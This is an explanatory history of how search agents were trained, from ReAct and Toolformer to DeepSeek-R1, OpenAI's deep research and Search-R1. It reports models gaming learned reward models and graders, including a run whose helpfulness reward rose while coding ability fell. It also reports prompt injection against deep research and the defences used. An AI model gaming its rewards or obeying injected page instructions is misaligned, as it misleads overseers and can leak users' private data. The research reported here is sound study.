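Sparrow learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons. A month after it appeared, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a search agent that needed six worked examples and no training. Over the next two years, most published search agents used cheaper methods than Sparrow's. Their developers either prompted an existing model to search or fine-tuned a model on text and trajectories that other models had largely written. Few developers still used human preferences or reinforcement learning.

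### ReAct

WebGPT took in a description of the browser and output a command, with no written reasoning in between. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had the model write a thought before each action. In the paper's notation, an ordinary agent chooses from a set A of actions, such as searching or opening a page. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. A thought gets no response from the search engine, but it affects later actions because it stays in the model's input.

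On the lighthouse question, the agent's first thought might be that it needs the designer's name and then the designer's birthplace. After reading the county history, it might note that Varley was the designer and that it still needs to find his birthplace.

The agent could search Wikipedia for a page by name, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer. A search returned only the first five sentences of the page, or similar titles if the page did not exist. Yao and colleagues kept the tool weak so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page. They wrote example trajectories by hand and put them in the prompt for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used six examples for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, the set of claims to check.

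| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning without search | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning without search, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Search without written thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
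| Best supervised systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly worse with ReAct than without search. Adding thoughts to search raised scores by about two points on each dataset. The best prompted results came from combining search with the model's own knowledge, but they were still far below those of supervised systems.

Yao and colleagues also read 200 trajectories to see what went wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model answered without search, but none of ReAct's. Nearly half of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and search. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. In 29%, the answer was right but did not match the key, as with "Port Ellery, Scotland".

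Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the simpler prompting methods. Yao and colleagues therefore collected 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the correct answer and trained the smaller models to reproduce them. ReAct then became the best method at both sizes, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter model with any prompting method. Training the models to answer from memory helped much less, probably because it taught them particular facts rather than how to look facts up.

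This was behaviour cloning in which a larger model produced the demonstrations and an answer key was used to filter them. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline would also train the small models only on successful attempts, but those attempts would be their own. Developers still train models to copy filtered trajectories, now often as a first stage before reinforcement learning. *WebShaper* (2025) describes a set of 5,000 trajectories for this purpose.

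ReAct also reported that a prompted model outperformed trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products where an agent has to find and buy an item that fits a description. An earlier agent trained to imitate 1,012 human trajectories succeeded 29.1% of the time, and 28.7% after further reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions. PaLM succeeded 30.1% of the time with a single example in its prompt, and 40.0% when the example included thoughts. PaLM was a far larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods themselves.

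*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in planning tasks, such as the text-based household game AlfWorld, to prompt examples that closely resemble the test problems. Small changes to those examples, such as using synonyms, affected the results. Planning in a household game differs from searching, but adding thoughts had improved results on HotpotQA by only 1.7 points. *WebSailor-V2* (2025) still uses the ReAct format for an agent trained with reinforcement learning, on the grounds that simple, general methods benefit most from additional computing power.

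### Toolformer labelled its own searches

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to use tools with only a handful of human-written examples for each. They wanted to avoid the cost of human annotation, and they also suspected that what people find useful may differ from what a model finds useful. Their model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and its five tools included a Wikipedia search engine. The training data came from ordinary web text:

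1. GPT-J read a few examples and then inserted possible tool calls into the text.
2. Software ran the calls and collected the results.
3. A filter kept a call only if its result made the next words easier to predict.
4. GPT-J trained on the text with the remaining calls in place.

The filter used the weighted loss L = −Σ w log p, where p is the probability that GPT-J gave to each of the next five tokens. The weights w fell from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth. A call survived if

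L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is GPT-J's loss when the input includes the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result. The threshold τ varied by tool.

Suppose the text reads "Varley was born in Port Ellery", with a search inserted before "Port". Without the search result, GPT-J gives "Port" a probability of 2% and then "Ellery" 1%. With the result, these rise to 60% and 90%, while the probabilities of the next three tokens stay the same. The loss falls by 1/3 × ln 30 + 4/15 × ln 90, or about 2.3, so the filter would keep this search at a threshold of 2. It kept 13,944 examples with Wikipedia searches at that threshold and 60,974 at a threshold of 1.

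Toolformer answered 26.3% of the questions in WebQuestions, compared with 18.4% for a GPT-J trained on the same text without tool calls. On TriviaQA the scores were 48.8% and 45.6%. GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger, did better on both without search. Much of the gain on WebQuestions depended on a rule added after training. When Toolformer always wrote its most likely next token, it used a tool on only 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%. Schick and colleagues therefore had the software start a tool call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely tokens, which happened on every question.

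Toolformer could not have made the series of searches that led from the lighthouse to Varley's birthplace. It could make only one call per question, and because GPT-J had generated each call in the training data independently, no search there built on an earlier one. Schick and colleagues wrote that a likely reason Toolformer scored below GPT-3 was that it could not refine a query or browse the results.

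### Two open successors to WebGPT

*WebCPM* (Qin, Cai and colleagues, 2023) followed WebGPT most closely. They objected that WebGPT's browser, dataset and trained models were not public, and built open versions in Chinese. Twenty-three people answered 5,500 questions while software recorded their 125,954 actions. Each question took an average of 22.9 actions, including 2.5 search queries.

Qin and colleagues trained separate models, with up to 10 billion parameters, to choose actions, write queries, extract facts and compose the answer. Judges found the system's answers at least as good as the human ones 32.5% of the time. The share was 45.5% when the answering model received facts that people had collected, and 25.5% when the facts came from a single search with the original question. By this measure, imitation closed about a third of the gap between a single search and a person's search.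 They left learning from human preferences to future work.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *WebGLM*, instead gave up browsing. They considered WebGPT's human data too expensive and its browsing too slow, at about 31 seconds per response for the 13-billion-parameter version. WebGLM sends the question to Google once, selects five paragraphs, writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Cheaper data replaced human work at each stage:

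- **Selecting paragraphs:** a small retrieval model learned from the references that a version of GPT-3 had used in its own answers.
- **Writing:** a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 45,000 answers by GPT-3, after filters had removed another 38,000, mostly for problems with their citations.
- **Scoring:** a reward model learned from 230,000 pairs of answers on public forums, where users' votes showed which was more popular.

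WebGLM kept both best-of-n and human preferences, but took the preferences from forum votes instead of hired labelers. Because of a bias in the votes, the scorer at first favoured long answers, so Liu and colleagues shortened the longest ones in its training data.

Judges ranked answers to 200 questions from WebGPT's public demonstration. They preferred WebGLM's answer to a human one 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the largest WebGPT and 18% for the 13-billion-parameter version. On a scale from 0 to 3, the relevance of WebGLM's references averaged 1.98, below the largest WebGPT's 2.51 but above the smaller one's 1.78. A single search could therefore support answers that people liked almost as much as the largest WebGPT's, even though that model's browsing had found more relevant references.

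### Self-RAG: a critic inside the model

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to judge its sources and its own sentences as it wrote. The model adds special markers to its text that show whether to retrieve passages, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is, from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 supplied between 4,000 and 20,000 example labels for each type of marker, because human labels would have been expensive. A 7-billion-parameter critic was trained on these labels and then added markers to a training set of 150,000 examples. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 then learned to write both the text and the markers by ordinary next-word prediction. The loss excluded the retrieved passages, so the model did not learn to imitate them. Asai and colleagues point out that this takes far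 less compute than PPO, because the critic runs only before the main training begins.

When the finished model asks for passages, it writes a candidate sentence for each one. The software ranks the candidates by

p(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The last three terms use the probability of the best marker of each type. If the model gives "fully supported" a 60% chance against the two alternatives, the support term is 0.6. An operator who cares most about evidence can raise the support term's weight without retraining the model.

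On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, 66.9% of the smaller Self-RAG model's citations were precise. The figure was 5.0% for a Llama 2 model trained on the same questions and answers without markers or passages, but that model had not been taught to cite. Self-RAG did not improve correctness on ASQA, scoring 30.0% against the Llama 2 model's 31.0%. On short questions about obscure subjects, Self-RAG scored 54.9% against 48.7%.

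Self-RAG learned when to search but did not learn to write queries. The retrieval system used the question and the preceding text as its query, so the model is not fully a browsing agent.

### ReST meets ReAct

Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023), in *REST Meets ReAct*, trained an agent that reasons and searches in several steps. A large prompted model produced the first trajectories, and the researchers used feedback from a model, rather than from people, to guide which ones the agent learned from. They fine-tuned the agent on these trajectories, collected new ones and repeated the process. After two rounds, a small model with roughly a hundredth of the parameters performed about as well as the large prompted one on difficult multi-step questions.

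"ReST meets ReAct" called its method "growing-batch reinforcement learning", although the model trains in rounds on stored trajectories rather than being updated after each new attempt. The method needs no human demonstrations or preferences, but a trajectory that the judge model wrongly approves can become a training example in the next round.

Other researchers developed the idea for agents in general. *Re-ReST* (2024) has a second model repair poor trajectories, using feedback based on the correct answers, before the agent copies them. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) goes further and applies a policy gradient with success-or-failure rewards, but in AlfWorld and WebShop rather than open web search.

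### Why reinforcement learning on browsing was rare

Researchers gave some reasons at the time. Others are inferences from their results.

| Possible reason | Stated or inferred | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels cost too much | Stated | Yao and colleagues, Schick and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all say so |
| Reinforcement learning needs too much computing | Stated | Liu and colleagues and Asai and colleagues |
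| WebGPT's browser and data were not public | Stated as an obstacle to research on web search | Qin and colleagues |
| Models could read only short inputs | Limit stated, effect on reinforcement learning inferred | It restricted ReAct's examples and WebCPM's view of past pages |
| Prompted models already did well | Inferred | ReAct's result on WebShop |
| Training was unstable or hard to tune | Inferred | Nakano and colleagues' experience with WebGPT |

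The cost of labels, the most common explanation, accounts for why researchers gave up human demonstrations and preferences, but not for why they didn't use reinforcement learning with an answer key, as Buck and colleagues had in 2017. HotpotQA came with an answer key, and Yao and colleagues used it to select their 3,000 trajectories. They could also have used it to reward the model for correct answers.

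Computing costs and the weakness of small models are a more likely explanation. Models cheap enough to train searched badly when prompted, as the smaller versions of PaLM did, so many of their attempts would have earned no reward. The models that searched well were very expensive to train, and most researchers could only prompt models like GPT-4, not train them. Copying a strong model's trajectories avoided both problems. This is also an inference, since none of these experiments compared the two kinds of training on the same search agent.

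### Search-o1: a reasoning model with a search prompt

By late 2024, developers had used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview (32 billion parameters), a search engine without training it further. Its reasoning on hard science questions contained the word "perhaps" more than 30 times on average, which the researchers took as a sign of missing knowledge.

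Li and colleagues prompted QwQ to search whenever it needed a fact, in the same loop that *Search-R1* later used. Inserting whole web pages would have interrupted the reasoning, so a separate run of the same model read them first and passed on only the information relevant to the current step. The researchers thought this was necessary partly because training for reasoning had weakened such models' ability to understand long documents.

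The table gives QwQ's scores in per cent. The multi-step column shows the average exact match over HotpotQA and three similar datasets, and the single-fact column shows the average over Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Method | PhD-level science | Multi-step questions | Single-fact questions | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 58.1 | 26.8 | 38.4 | 33.0 |
| One search with the original question | 58.6 | 33.9 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
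| The model's own searches | 61.6 | 41.8 | 47.8 | 26.8 |
| Search-o1 (own searches, separate reading) | 63.6 | 44.0 | 48.7 | 33.0 |

Search-o1 helped most on questions that require finding one fact in order to look up the next. On single-fact questions it was barely better than one ordinary search, and in programming it only matched the model without search. On a set of 198 science questions, it answered 11 more correctly than the model without search. On a larger set of science questions, it scored 57.9% overall, higher than the human physicists, chemists and biologists, who also had to answer questions outside their own fields. In chemistry it scored 40.7%, compared with 72.6% for the chemists.

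Li and colleagues concluded that ordinary models cannot use search effectively for complex problems. Their science results support this, since Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model the same size as QwQ, did no better with its own searches than with a single search. But on the multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 41.9% with its own searches and QwQ averaged 41.8%. Training in reasoning had not made QwQ better at searching on these questions, where searching helped most.

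Search-o1 did not improve with use because searching never changed the model's weights. Within months, Jin and colleagues used it as one of the prompted baselines for *Search-R1*, which learned from its own searches.

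## Reasoning models and OpenAI's deep research, early 2025

In February 2025, two months after the first "deep research" products began to appear, OpenAI released one that it had trained to search using reinforcement learning. The method came from reasoning models, which had learned to solve mathematics and programming problems by being rewarded for correct answers. Buck and colleagues had rewarded a query rewriter for correct answers in 2017, but the new models were far larger and could solve some of the problems before this training began.

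### Reasoning learned from correct answers

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o.

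OpenAI did not describe the reward in its announcement. In a talk that OpenAI (2025) published later, Isa Fulford, one of its researchers, explained that the model receives a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and that its reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

DeepSeek published a much fuller recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers trained a model called R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it demonstrations of reasoning. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

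reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, the accuracy part was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For programming, software ran the model's code on test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they are hard to check.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a policy gradient that needs no value network. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt with reward r had the weight

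A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its weight is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect.

Buck and colleagues had also used the average reward of several attempts as a baseline, while WebGPT used a value network. DeepSeek's researchers note that this network is usually about as large as the policy, and that predicting the reward is especially hard when a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In their test on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but careful tuning brought it nearly level. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed fewer computing resources and less tuning.

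DeepSeek also let the policy move much further from its starting point. R1-Zero's KL penalty had one-twentieth the weight of WebGPT's, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. They wanted to leave room for exploration over thousands of steps. This would be riskier with a learned reward, which the policy could over-optimise.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, though longer responses would contain more of these words anyway. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy jumped, which is stronger evidence that the extra length was useful.

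The starting accuracy of 15.6% was important because it gave the model some rewards to learn from, whereas Nogueira's untrained web navigation agent had earned almost none. DeepSeek's researchers say their base model had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Their early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and they succeeded only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. This supports the suggestion in the previous section that small models had held back reinforcement learning, but size was not a strict limit, since a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after similar training.

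Small models also learned more from examples that DeepSeek had generated with R1 than from their own reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the same base model scored 72.6% after supervised training on the R1 examples.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a learned reward model for either final answers or intermediate steps. Its researchers had observed that a model can exploit such rewards during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to correct this takes more computing and complicates training.

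They had tried process rewards early in the project and give three reasons for abandoning them:

- **Defining a step:** it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins in general reasoning.
- **Judging a step:** automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale.
- **Exploitation:** a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", a claim for which they cite Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation.

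The first objection is weaker for a search agent, because each query and each page it opens is a separate action. The second still applies, since a query that finds nothing may rule out a wrong lead. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a clear example of the third. With a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, an agent's process reward kept rising while its success rate peaked and then fell. The paper's explanations include too little training data and a policy that had drifted too far. A developer could try to correct both, so "inevitably" may be too strong. DeepSeek's researchers also caution that their failure does not prove the approach cannot work.

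They did find process reward models good at choosing among finished responses. Similarly, OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 93% by ranking 1,000 attempts at each problem with a learned scoring function. As with WebGPT, a learned score was useful for selecting answers even though it could be a poor target for training.

DeepSeek still made some use of learned rewards. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so the researchers trained a second model, R1, in several stages. They began with a cold start, a short round of supervised training on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten to be more readable. After this the model solved only 59.0% of the AIME problems, but reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%.

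The last stage of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, chose the better response in each pair. The researchers used these rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. Even so, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 during the last stage.

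R1 could not use a search engine, but its researchers thought it would not be hard to build an environment for training models to search. *Search-R1* and other open projects soon built such environments.

### How OpenAI trained deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025. A user makes a request in ChatGPT, and the agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web before it returns a report with citations. OpenAI built it from an early version of o3, the successor to o1.

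In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said it had used "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". Here "end-to-end" means that one model learns the whole task, from the first search to the final report. Three weeks later, OpenAI added in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had created new browsing datasets for this training. Training on them taught the model to search, click, scroll, interpret files, use Python for calculations and graphs, and combine information from many websites.

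Deep research's browser was similar to WebGPT's. In the OpenAI talk, Fulford's colleague Zhiqing (Edward) Sun described it as a simplified browser with a fixed set of actions, including search, click and scroll. Unlike WebGPT, the model wrote reasoning before using a tool, then read the result and continued reasoning, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

In one training question that Sun gave as an example, the model had to find a paper published between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The paper's first two authors were at Google Research, the third was at New York University, and the last was at both Google Research and Brown University. Finding it might require a program to collect all the papers and then searches for the authors' affiliations, but a grader can check the answer quickly because it is a single title.

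Not all the training tasks had answers like this. According to the system card, they ranged from questions with a known correct answer to more open-ended ones with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading. A reasoning model graded both kinds. **The first prominent search agent trained in this way therefore did not rely on answer matching alone.**

Using a reasoning model as a grader helps even when there is a known answer. Unlike exact match, it can recognise that "Port Ellery, Scotland" agrees with "Port Ellery". A rubric extends training to questions that have no single answer. For a report on rent control, it might ask whether the report covers the effects on both current tenants and the supply of new housing. (This example is invented; a later section explains how developers turn rubrics into rewards.)

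With open-ended grading, the agent can also learn to exploit the grader, a risk DeepSeek had tried to limit. DeepSeek's researchers found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a known one, but considered this method much less suitable for long or open-ended writing. OpenAI's grader at least had explicit criteria to apply, unlike a reward model that has to learn them from people's choices. The system card does not explain how OpenAI prevented the agent from exploiting the grader.

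OpenAI also trained the agent to resist prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. In the company's tests, text-only attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4.0% of the time before it added protections, and nearly all failed afterwards. One protection restricted the agent's ability to open arbitrary web addresses, which made it harder for an attacker to make the agent send out private information inside an address.

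### Why the team chose browsing and end-to-end training

Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained their choices in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast interview three weeks after the launch. About a year earlier, Fulford said, OpenAI was having great success with reinforcement learning on mathematics and science. The team wanted to try the same methods on tasks people do in their daily work. Many of these involve online research, which requires a model to reason, judge between sources and be creative about where to look.

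In the later talk, she added that the team did not want to rely only on skills from mathematics and programming carrying over to such tasks. The team also saw browsing as a step towards scientific discovery, because researchers need to be able to review existing work before adding to it.

Tobin summed up end-to-end training as "you get what you optimize for". His argument for it came partly from his time at a start-up that had built agents as scripted workflows, in which a person sets the sequence of steps and a language model makes the decisions at certain points. He found these workflows quick to prototype, but they soon failed in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also made poor decisions because nobody had trained them for those particular choices.

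In the lighthouse example, a workflow might search for the engineer's name and then for his birthplace. If the only useful page was a scanned membership roll, the workflow would need a step its designer had not thought of. A trained agent could change its plan if training had rewarded similar changes.

Fulford still recommended scripts for predictable tasks, and Tobin preferred ordinary code for firm rules, such as keeping a model away from a particular database. Fulford also credited much of the agent's analytical ability to o3 itself. The launch results do not include a scripted agent built on the same model, so they cannot separate o3's contribution from the effect of working without a script.

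### Results at launch

Deep research correctly answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. This was a record at the time. The next best model in OpenAI's comparison, o3-mini, scored 13.0% on the questions without images. Deep research could use a browser and Python during the test, so its lead reflects its tools as well as its training.

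GAIA tests agents on questions that require browsing and other tools. Deep research averaged 67.4% with one attempt per question, compared with the previous record of 63.6%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 72.6%, so repeated attempts still helped after reinforcement learning. Many of GAIA's answers had leaked online, so OpenAI blocked several websites to stop the agent from finding them. By late March, Fulford thought other systems had beaten deep research's score.

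OpenAI also tested the agent on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The agent answered 86% correctly and gave false information in 13% of cases, compared with 55% and 20% for o1. The 13% figure was somewhat too high because parts of the answer key were out of date. For example, the agent might correctly list more children for a well-known person than the key did. Training with an outdated answer key would penalize an agent for finding newer information.

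The agent had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty. On a test of social bias, it correctly answered "unknown" to 63% of the ambiguous questions. o1 scored 96%, so reinforcement learning on reasoning does not by itself prevent a model from admitting it doesn't know.

### What OpenAI left out and what it added later

The launch post and system card do not give the number of training tasks, the proportion graded by rubric or the weight of each criterion. They also do not state whether the model imitated any browsing demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. Tobin called high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys" to the project, so the missing details concern a part the team considered important. Fulford said that during training the team tried to make sure citations were correct, but did not explain how.

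OpenAI's researchers said a little more in July 2025, when the company combined deep research with Operator, an agent that could click and type on ordinary websites. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Sun said they had again used o1's training technique and had rewarded the model for completing tasks correctly and efficiently. They gave it a text browser, a visual browser and other tools, and let it discover when to use each. Sun thought they could reliably improve a model on any task whose result they could grade.

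Fulford said that the datasets were tiny compared with those used to pretrain a language model. But Casey Chu, who had worked on Operator, pointed out that a model must be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning can improve it. His team had spent two or three years getting its model to that point for visual browsing. Such preparation can include human demonstrations, as it did for WebGPT, so deep research may also have been trained on them, even though OpenAI described its training as "end-to-end reinforcement learning".

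## Search-R1 and the open recipes of 2025

In March 2025, a month after OpenAI launched deep research, three groups of researchers published open recipes for training search agents with reinforcement learning: Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch. Each group took DeepSeek's idea of rewarding correct answers and applied it to much smaller open models. None needed people to record searches or compare answers. Search-R1 became the usual reference point. *What Broke & Why*, a practical report on reinforcement learning published in November 2026, still uses the 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 as its baseline.

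DeepSeek's early experiments with small models had failed in mathematics, but Search-R1 worked with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, probably because its questions were easier. With a single search and no extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 30% of the test questions correctly, so even its early attempts would have earned some rewards.

### Four actions and a reward of 0 or 1

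Jin and colleagues gave the model a prompt of a few sentences, asking it to reason first whenever it got new information, to search as often as it chose if it lacked some knowledge, and to answer without a detailed explanation. They left out advice on how to search or when to double-check because they wanted to see what the model would learn from the reward.

The model's queries go to a search program based on E5, a neural network that represents texts as lists of numbers. E5 can match a query with a passage that uses different words, which BM25 cannot. The program returns the three closest passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If the model stops without writing a query or an answer, the software adds a line, written as if by the model, saying that the action was incorrect and that the model will rethink.

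The agent gets at most four actions, including the answer. In the published algorithm, if the fourth action is another search, the attempt ends without an answer to score. The lighthouse question would just fit within this limit, with one failed search, one that finds the designer, one that finds his birthplace, and then the answer.

The reward was only the exact-match score of the final answer. Jin and colleagues added no reward for correct formatting because their models already followed the format well. Like DeepSeek, they avoided a learned reward model. The questions came from the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and training took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs. By comparison, people had spent about 5,000 hours recording demonstrations and comparing answers for WebGPT.

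### Leaving the search results out of the loss

In each attempt, the model writes the reasoning, the queries and the answer, while the search program supplies the passages. In theory, the policy gradient has no term for the passages, because they come from the environment. But a language model can assign a probability to any token, including those in a Wikipedia passage, so ordinary training software would treat the passages as if the model had written them. A correct answer would then make the model more likely to write those passages itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to.

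Jin and colleagues prevented this with a mask that marks each token as 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if the search program supplied it. The loss counts only the tokens marked 1. The retrieved passages still affect what the model writes next.

Without a mask, the passages could dominate training. If an agent makes three searches that return 500 tokens each and writes 200 tokens itself, 88% of the text comes from the search program. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 30.3% to 26.2%. The smaller model then scored slightly lower than an untrained model of the same size with one ordinary search (27.0%).

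### Five attempts at one question

Jin and colleagues compared PPO, the method used for WebGPT, with GRPO, the method used for R1-Zero. Both maximise the following expression, averaged over the tokens that the model wrote:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the same 20% limit as in WebGPT's training. A is the advantage, which is positive if the attempt went better than expected. The methods calculate it differently:

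- **PPO:** A = R − V, where R is the final reward and V is the value network's prediction at that token. (This is the form it takes with Search-R1's settings, leaving aside the KL penalty, which PPO subtracts from the reward.)
- **GRPO:** A is the weight from R1-Zero's training, which compares an attempt's reward with its group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective.

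Search-R1's GRPO version made five attempts at each question. Suppose the answer key for the lighthouse question holds only "Port Ellery" and the attempts end like this:

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Port Ellery" | 1 | +1.2 |
| 2 | "Port Ellery, Scotland" | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | "Port Marden" | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | "Port Ellery" | 1 | +1.2 |
| 5 | Four searches, no answer | 0 | −0.8 |

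The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct attempt gets 0.6 / 0.49, or about 1.2, and each wrong one gets −0.4 / 0.49, or about −0.8. Exact match again penalises the good searches in attempt 2. If all five attempts began with the same query, the effects of the two correct and three wrong attempts on that query would roughly cancel out (2 × 1.2 = 3 × 0.8), and the model would learn almost nothing about the query, however useful it was.

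If all five attempts fail or all five succeed, every advantage is zero, so GRPO learns only from questions that the model gets right on some attempts but not all. A later section describes remedies. PPO can still learn from questions where every attempt gets the same reward, because its baseline is a prediction that may differ from that reward.

### What Search-R1 gained

Jin and colleagues tested the agents on seven datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA need a single fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle need several steps. The agents had not trained on five of the seven. The table gives the average exact match in per cent, and its Search-R1 results come from training with PPO. A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests.

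| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer, no search | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| One search with the original question | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Prompted searches between reasoning steps (IRCoT) | 23.9 | 18.1 |
| Search-o1 | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.7 | 17.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Search-R1 from a base model | 43.1 | 30.3 |
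| Search-R1 from an instruction-tuned model | 38.5 | 32.5 |

Jin and colleagues report relative gains of 41% (12.7 percentage points) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% (5.5 points) for the 3-billion-parameter model over answering with a single search, the best of the other methods. These figures use the better starting model at each size, the base model at 7 billion and the instruction-tuned one at 3 billion. With the other starting models, the relative gains are 27% and 12%.

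The 7-billion-parameter agent improved most over a single search on questions where it had to find one fact before looking up the next. It averaged 36.1% on the four multi-step datasets, compared with 20.0% for a single search, and 52.5% on the other three, compared with 44.2%. Search-o1, which prompted the model to choose its own searches without training it to do so, did worse than a single search at both model sizes. Prompting had worked much better with the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, so small models seem to need training before they benefit from choosing their own queries.

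Some of the improvement could have come from learning to phrase answers like the answer key. Even without search, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 9.5 points. The comparison does not include a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer after one fixed search, which would show how much of the gain came from better searching. It also does not include a model trained to imitate good search trajectories, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning beats imitation.

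In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) copied Search-R1's setup and got slightly lower scores, 40.3% with the larger model and 28.9% with the smaller one. The larger model's score is a relative gain of 33% over the original single-search baseline, rather than 41%.

### How the agent's behaviour changed

During the first 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model's responses became much shorter as it dropped filler words, while its reward rose only slightly. After that, both length and reward rose considerably. The model was searching more often, and each search added passages to the text. Instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and learned faster, but the base models eventually reached similar training rewards.

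Jin and colleagues give the example of a question about the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and searched for her birthplace, which gave the correct answer, McComb, Mississippi. It then made a third search, for the location of McComb.

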